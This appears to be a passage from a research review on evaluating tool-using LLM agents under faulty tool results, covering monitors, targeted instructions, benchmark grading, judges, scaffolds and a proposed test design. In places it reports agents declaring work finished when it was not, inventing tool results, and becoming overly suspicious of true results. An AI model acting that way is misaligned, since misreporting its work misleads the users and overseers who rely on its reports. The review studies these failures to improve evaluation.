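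The researchers added a monitor that checked the agent's work against structured tool outputs and pointed out what to correct, without blocking its actions. Correct recoveries rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. This is some of the most direct evidence that a check can help with silent failures. However, if a tool returns a plausible but false price and the agent repeats it accurately, the agent's claim will match the tool's output, so this kind of check may miss the error.

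*FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) gives an agent short instructions only when it reaches a state that has led to failures before. For example, an agent might start a server, confirm that it responds and finish, but the server then shuts down when the agent's session ends. With FIRE, when the agent tries to finish, it receives an instruction to restart the server so that it keeps running, then test it with a separate command. A few of FIRE's rules instead block a destructive command.

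To test whether the content of these instructions mattered, the researchers ran Terra, the middle tier of GPT-5.6, under five conditions in random order. The table shows the number of successful attempts.

| Added instructions | Targeted tasks (28 attempts) | Other tasks (32 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE's specific instructions | 17 | 21 |
| None | 11 | 20 |
| Generic review text at the same moments | 10 | 19 |
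| Always verify the result | 11 | 16 |
| Reconsider the solution | 12 | 18 |

Only the specific instructions helped much. They beat generic text given at the same moments by 25 points, but the sample is small and the main test fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.061). Both researchers are founders of the company that develops the software.

Broad rules can be expensive. The top tier, Sol, solved 73.6% of the full set of 87 tasks on both attempts with FIRE, compared with 64.4% without it. But Sol's instructions appeared on 81 tasks, and its total cost rose by 47.7%. Terra's narrower set of instructions appeared on 15 tasks and raised its cost by 0.9%.

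FIRE mostly addresses mistakes by the agent, since the tools in its tests generally worked. The same is true of *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which turns past runs into a graph. Each point in the graph is an action, and each link carries the observation that came between two actions. A small neural network uses the graph to judge the agent's next action before it runs. If the action looks wrong, for instance because it repeats an earlier one or comes before a necessary step, the system warns the agent, which then chooses again.

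In tests with agents that used GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma3-27B, the network labelled 62% to 93% of actions correctly, depending on the task and the agent, and the warnings raised the pass rate by an average of 14.69%. Much less accurate detectors also improved performance in most cases, so accurate diagnosis may not explain the whole gain. A comparison with warnings at random moments, or with generic text as in FIRE, would help to show how much of the gain depends on accuracy.

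The graph method is also poorly suited to plausible false results. If a lookup wrongly reports a room at €120, booking it looks just like the right next step in a successful run.

### Ordinary engineering

Programmers dealt with unreliable services long before language models, and many of their checks don't require the agent to judge anything. A scaffold can automatically retry failed calls, which gets past brief outages but does not help with silent faults.

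The scaffold can also check values against known limits, for example to reject a negative price or a check-out date before check-in. It applies these rules on every call, whereas a model may overlook the problem. But limits don't catch a wrong value within the normal range, such as a price of €120 instead of €210 at a hotel where rooms normally cost €100 to €250.

The agent could catch that error by checking the price against a second supplier with its own data. If the two prices differ, the agent needs a way to decide which is right, or it has to stop. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues found that rejecting bad evidence helps only when the agent has a reliable alternative.

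Finally, the scaffold can check whether an action had the intended effect. After the Lisbon booking, it could retrieve the reservation and compare the hotel, dates and total price with the traveller's request. This could show that the agent booked the wrong hotel or that the real price is €210. The check has to happen while the booking can still be cancelled, and it will miss the error if the reservation record contains the same false data.

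*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) supports this kind of check. Its agents produced computer-aided designs, and a silent failure occurred when an agent called a design finished and it displayed properly but did not meet the requirements. This happened in 22 of 156 attempts without tools and in 5 of 156 when the agent had to check its design before calling it finished. When agents got the same feedback but had a looser rule for claiming completion, silent failures rose to 14. Agents who said they had finished were right 96.0% of the time under the strict rule and 67.6% under the looser one. The errors came from the agents rather than from broken tools, but reading back the result would expose some tool faults too.

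### The cost of false alarms

A check that catches many faults may also reject many good results, especially when faults are rare. Suppose 2% of lookups return a false value, and a check flags 80% of false values and 5% of true ones. Out of 1,000 lookups, it will correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag 49, so about three quarters of its alarms will be false. A false alarm does little harm if the agent just repeats the lookup, but if the agent abandons the task after every alarm, the check will stop 49 sound tasks to catch 16 bad results.

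At a fault rate of 40%, fewer than one in ten of the same check's alarms would be false. An agent trained or tested at that rate may therefore seem sensibly cautious but be too suspicious for everyday use, where faults are rarer.

Noisy training has so far shown no general sign of making agents less successful or too cautious when tools work properly. On clean tasks, the agents that Chen and colleagues trained with noise did slightly better than those trained without it, and Zhou and colleagues' agents did about as well. The noise-trained Qwen3-8B also made fewer tool calls on clean retail tasks than the clean-trained one, 6.7 compared with 7.4, so it had not learned to check everything twice. A general instruction to verify is more worrying. In FIRE's experiment, agents succeeded 16 times rather than 20 with such an instruction on tasks that the specific instructions did not target, although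 a difference of four could be chance. The figures for Kaynar and colleagues' monitor come from runs with faults, so they don't measure how often it objects to good results.

An agent could learn to reject every surprising tool result and still have a good average score on clean tasks, because most correct results are unsurprising. The scores reported for the four training methods do not separate out results that are surprising but true, such as a real promotional rate of €12 a night.

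## How can a robustness test mislead its reader?

An agent that handles bad tool results well may still score low under faults because the fault made the task impossible, the agent had no way to notice it, or the grader failed good runs. A high score can also mislead, for instance if the agent hardly used the faulty tool or if the scaffold, rather than the agent, recovered from the fault. Recent audits have found all of these problems in real tests.

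### Could the agent have done better?

Some faults make a task impossible to complete. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), which tests agents on bioinformatics, corrupted some input files so badly that later programs could not read them. Those runs could end early regardless of what the agent intended, so their failure is weak evidence of poor judgement.

Other faults leave the task solvable but give the agent no sign that a result is wrong. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) had five models answer chemistry questions by looking up properties of molecules, such as their energy. Each tool call had a 15% chance of returning a wrong result. The models used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases that the researchers could classify. An incorrect energy of −46.2465 does not look wrong at a glance. Repeating the lookup would usually have exposed the error,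 because errors occurred independently on each call, but the models did so in only 2 of 718 cases. They had no particular reason to, and repeating every lookup would have doubled the number of calls.

The timing of contrary evidence also matters. In one case from *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an agent asks a tool to change a flight, and the tool reports success without changing anything. Rereading the reservation would reveal this. An agent that tells the customer the flight has changed before rereading the reservation has failed to check, but it has not ignored any evidence. In 44 runs, agents relied on a false result and contrary evidence eventually appeared, but the evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of them.

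He and colleagues therefore include a fault in their benchmark only if some permitted sequence of calls can expose it in time. This proves that an agent could have detected the fault, but a sensible agent might still not have looked for it.

### Did every agent meet the fault?

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi planned to corrupt a tool result in 248 runs, but in 27 of them the agent never called the affected tool. They left those runs out. If they had kept them, an agent that never called the tool would have appeared to resist the fault.

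Exposure can also distort results in the other direction. If every call has the same chance of a fault, an agent that makes more calls because it is struggling will meet more faults. For the model nemotron-3-ultra, Adeniji and colleagues found a gap of about 26 percentage points between runs with and without a fault. The gap was 8.4 points when they compared runs only by whether the first call was faulty, which is random. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by placing the error at the first tool call for every model, but their test cannot show how agents handle later faults.

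The first version of *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), which appeared in April 2026 and has since been revised, contains an extreme case. Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95% of planted errors, but it had run no tool in 165 of the 175 runs with a planted error, and often invented the results. It failed about 95% of tasks with or without a planted error, so the error could hardly lower its score.

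### What a right answer can hide

In a second experiment by Adeniji and colleagues, a calculator sometimes gave wrong answers to simple arithmetic. When it returned 5 for 2 × 3, Claude Opus 4.8 carried on with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the mistake. The model made silent corrections like this in 260 of 460 cases, so a correct final answer doesn't show that the calculator worked.

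A robustness test can mislead when the agent can do the tested task without the tool but then moves on to work it can't. The five models that did both tasks used the calculator's wrong results in 11% of arithmetic cases and 63% of chemistry cases. The numbers and the errors also differed between the tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but good results in arithmetic were a poor guide to chemistry.

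Grading each step can reveal that an agent reached the right answer through faulty steps, but a rule as strict as Wang and colleagues' also fails agents that recover from an error.

### One run or several?

An average success rate does not show whether an agent can repeat a success. A measure called pass^k does, because it is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

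pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An agent with an 80% chance per attempt has a 0.8⁴ = 41% chance of succeeding four times out of four.

A benchmark's pass^4 is the chance that an agent succeeds on all four attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. Two agents with the same 80% average success rate can have a pass^4 anywhere from 41% to 80%. It is 41% if the agent has an 80% chance on every task, and 80% if it always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 99.8% with four attempts for the agent that has an 80% chance on every task. Pass@k is useful when somebody can check several drafts and keep the best one, but not when the agent pays for a hotel room on every attempt.

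A model's results can vary between runs even when its temperature is set to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. When Adeniji and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b twice on 432 questions under identical conditions, on 8% of them one run was right and the other wrong. On a set of 30 problems, nemotron-3-ultra solved 21 in one run and 27 in each of two others with the same step and token limits. A tester who had changed a setting after the first run could easily have credited the change with the improvement.

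### Points or per cent?

Researchers express the loss in score from faults in two ways. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) subtracts the score with faults from the clean score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the score with faults by the clean score and caps the result at 1.

Suppose one model's score falls from 0.87 to 0.56 and another's from 0.53 to 0.37. The first loses almost twice as many percentage points, 31 against 16, but as a share of the starting score the losses are much closer, at 36% and 30%.

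Measuring the drop as a share of the clean score instead of in points can reverse a ranking. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Qwen3-8B without added training lost 4.4 points under noise and the noise-trained Qwen3-32B lost 5.6, so the small model seems more robust. But the small model lost 23% of its clean score, while the large one lost 15%.

A drop in percentage points shows how many more tasks in a hundred will fail because of faults, while the percentage of the fault-free score that remains shows how much of its ability the agent keeps. Both measures can make a weak agent look robust. It has few points to lose, and if it solves 2% of tasks with or without faults, it keeps 100% of its ability. A reader therefore needs to see the agent's scores both with and without faults.

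### Has reliability risen with ability?

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics capture |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
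| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches accuracy, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

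where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one with an 80% success rate scores 0.36. The metric thus separates consistency from accuracy, since an agent can be consistently wrong. It is somewhat generous when there are few runs. With the five runs per task used here, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

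The researchers tested 15 models released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of research problems, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and stated their confidence more accurately, but they were not much more consistent. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

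Most models scored close to the maximum for tool faults. These faults were mainly technical, such as failed calls and authentication errors, and each had a 20% chance of occurring, which may explain why other benchmarks found much larger losses. A high score is therefore little evidence that an agent can cope when a tool returns a plausible but false price. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark.

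### Can the grader be trusted?

A fixed answer key can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. The agents looked better calibrated with the faulty tasks removed, since a wrong key makes a rightly confident agent seem overconfident. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a finding that an agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline tasks. This can happen when a grader treats an unchanged database as success.

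In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). One of the benchmarks uses a language model as its judge, and its score for the same set-up ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 evaluations.

A judge can also seem to detect faults when it has no evidence of them. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted errors in correct customer-service runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of error left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge based on Qwen2.5-14B, given only the request and the reply, flagged 34% to 76% of these errors, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so the difference between the two rates, which is the useful figure, was zero.

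When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these errors and none of 100 clean runs. It still missed most of the false promises Mohammadi had added to the replies. Both judges in the study were small, older models, so stronger ones may do better.

Gurram's audit shows how a grader can hide the effect of a fault. In each test, one value in the agent's first tool call was changed, for example from London to Manchester, so the tool returned accurate data about the wrong city. The same model also did each task without the change. The table shows, for each grader, how much the error rate rose across 1,085 such pairs.

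| Grader | Change in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Program that checks calls, values and results | +22.0 |
| Majority of three model judges | +2.5 |
| Text matching | −3.2 |

The judges and the text matcher compared answers with references such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task but do not contain the answer. The judges marked most answers wrong in both conditions, so their scores showed little of the difference between the two. The text matcher accepted answers about the wrong city because they shared words with the reference. Gurram developed the checking program partly on the same data. However, in 18 cases where the program and human graders disagreed, the tool records supported the program 16 times and never supported the humans.

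The revised audit also withdraws its earlier estimate that an error has about a 62% chance of spreading. The old method treated a wrong answer as evidence that the error had reached a given stage, so part of the result was true by definition. Noorain and colleagues' first scoring rule had a similar flaw.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a direct test of whether judges notice an altered tool result. The judge compares a correct trajectory with an altered copy and sees each pair in both orders. The test includes nine kinds of change, one of which is altering a tool result, but the paper gives no results for any of them. It reports only how one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged pairs of ordinary texts in which one text was damaged. The model preferred the undamaged text 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 48% of pairs.

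Other studies have tested stronger judges on agents' work. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), the best judge of tool use, GPT-5.3-Codex, was right 54.5% of the time. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges misclassified 9% to 24% of trajectories. *OmniStepBench* (2026) found 143 positive scores that the record of the run did not support, often because the judge mistook plausible text for completed work.

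Percentages of agreement can themselves mislead. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Adeniji and colleagues used a program to label whether agents had verified a tool's result. Its labels matched a human reviewer's on 83% of runs, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29. Verification was so rare that labelling every run as unverified would have matched the reviewer 93% of the time. Two people who labelled runs without seeing the program's labels also had a κ of 0.29 between them, so verification is hard to judge from a run's record, even for people.

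Judges do better with a narrow question and good evidence. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a judge given the database changes agreed with human experts on 86% of runs (κ = 0.71). In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with people in 92.2% of runs on whether an agent had recognised an earlier error (κ = 0.77). But a judge's error rate can depend on the runs it reads (*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026), so a judge that is accurate on one agent's runs may be less accurate on another's.

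### The agent or its scaffold?

A score can also come mostly from the software around the model, called the scaffold. ComtradeBench asks an agent to download trade records page by page from an unreliable service, clean them and submit them. Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple program with no language model scored 96.8. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues traced this to two faults in their own benchmark in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). The scaffold retried failed calls, removed duplicates and submitted the records, so the model had almost nothing to decide. The scorer checked the format and the agent's own report instead of whether the records were correct, so invented records received the same score as correct ones, 0.987.

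The test needed repairs to both its scaffold and its scorer. All models tied under the old scaffold, even when the scorer checked the true records, and under the old scorer a model that made its own decisions could still have earned nearly full marks for invented data. After both repairs, eight models scored between 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) and 0.000 (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B). The zeros are partly due to the clerical work of writing out all the cleaned records, which models now had to do themselves.

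The average scores on the repaired test also don't show how much the models differed in their worst runs. GPT-4o ranked fifth by average score but scored zero in its worst run, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

Scaffolds affect scores in other benchmarks too. Zhang and colleagues found that switching between τ-bench's four scaffolds changed one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed the ranking of models. In Adeniji and colleagues' chemistry task, gpt-oss-20b scored 52% with working tools because the software serving it often failed to recognise its tool calls. The model scored 97% on the runs where this software worked.

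When a scaffold retries failed calls, readers can mistakenly credit the model with the whole system's result. Retrying failed calls is good engineering, and a company that buys the whole system will want to know how the whole system performs.

### How the errors combine

Caban proposes a simple rule for how such problems add up:

*V* ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

Each factor is the share of valid information that survives one stage. *V*₁ covers the tasks, *V*₂ the simulated users and *V*₃ the grading. If the stages keep 70%, 80% and 75%, the final score keeps at most their product, 42%.

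The example treats the losses as independent. If they are read as shares of tasks, 70% of results would remain sound when all the flaws affect the same tasks, but only 25% when they affect different ones. Caban presents the rule as a rough guide rather than a theorem, and could not estimate *V*₃ for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined. Evidence on the separate stages is firmer. Changing the model that plays the user shifted agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points, and 26 of 55 papers on agent evaluation did not report a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

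### A sound test

A test built around tasks like the Lisbon booking could avoid most of these problems.

1. Write 200 tasks, each with a program that checks the actual bookings, payments and messages. A known solution must pass. An agent that does nothing and an agent that invents its results must both fail.
2. Choose the faults in advance and use the same ones for every model. For example, the first price lookup for a certain hotel always returns €120 instead of €210. Record whether the fault reached the agent.
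3. Prove that the corrupted task has a solution by running permitted calls that reveal the true price before the booking and then finish the job. Ask people who don't know about the faults to try the same tasks with the same tools.
4. Run each model with clean results, corrupted results and no feedback, keeping the prompt, scaffold and step limit the same. Include some surprising but true results, such as a real €12 promotion.
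5. Repeat every run at least five times. Publish the original scores and pass^k, and count technical failures separately. Calculate the margin of error from the number of tasks, because five attempts at one task are not five different tasks.
6. Score detection, recovery and outcome separately for the runs in which the fault arrived.

The table shows why the last step needs three scores. The traveller's limit is €150 a night, so the right outcome is a room at another hotel.

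| After the false €120 price, the agent … | Detected | Recovered | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks the hotel's site, finds €210 and books a suitable room elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| books a suitable room elsewhere because of its location | No | No | Yes |
| notices that two prices conflict but books anyway | Yes | No | No |
| books without checking | No | No | No |

A program can check the outcome of a run and most of the agent's recovery. It can also count extra tool calls, which matter because *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that agents that succeed despite noise may use much more computation. Checking whether the agent noticed the fault often requires a judge, because the only sign may be a remark in the agent's reasoning. The judge should see the whole trajectory and also grade the matching clean runs, and people should label a random sample of runs from every agent. With 200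 tasks, three conditions and five repeats, the test takes 3,000 runs per model.
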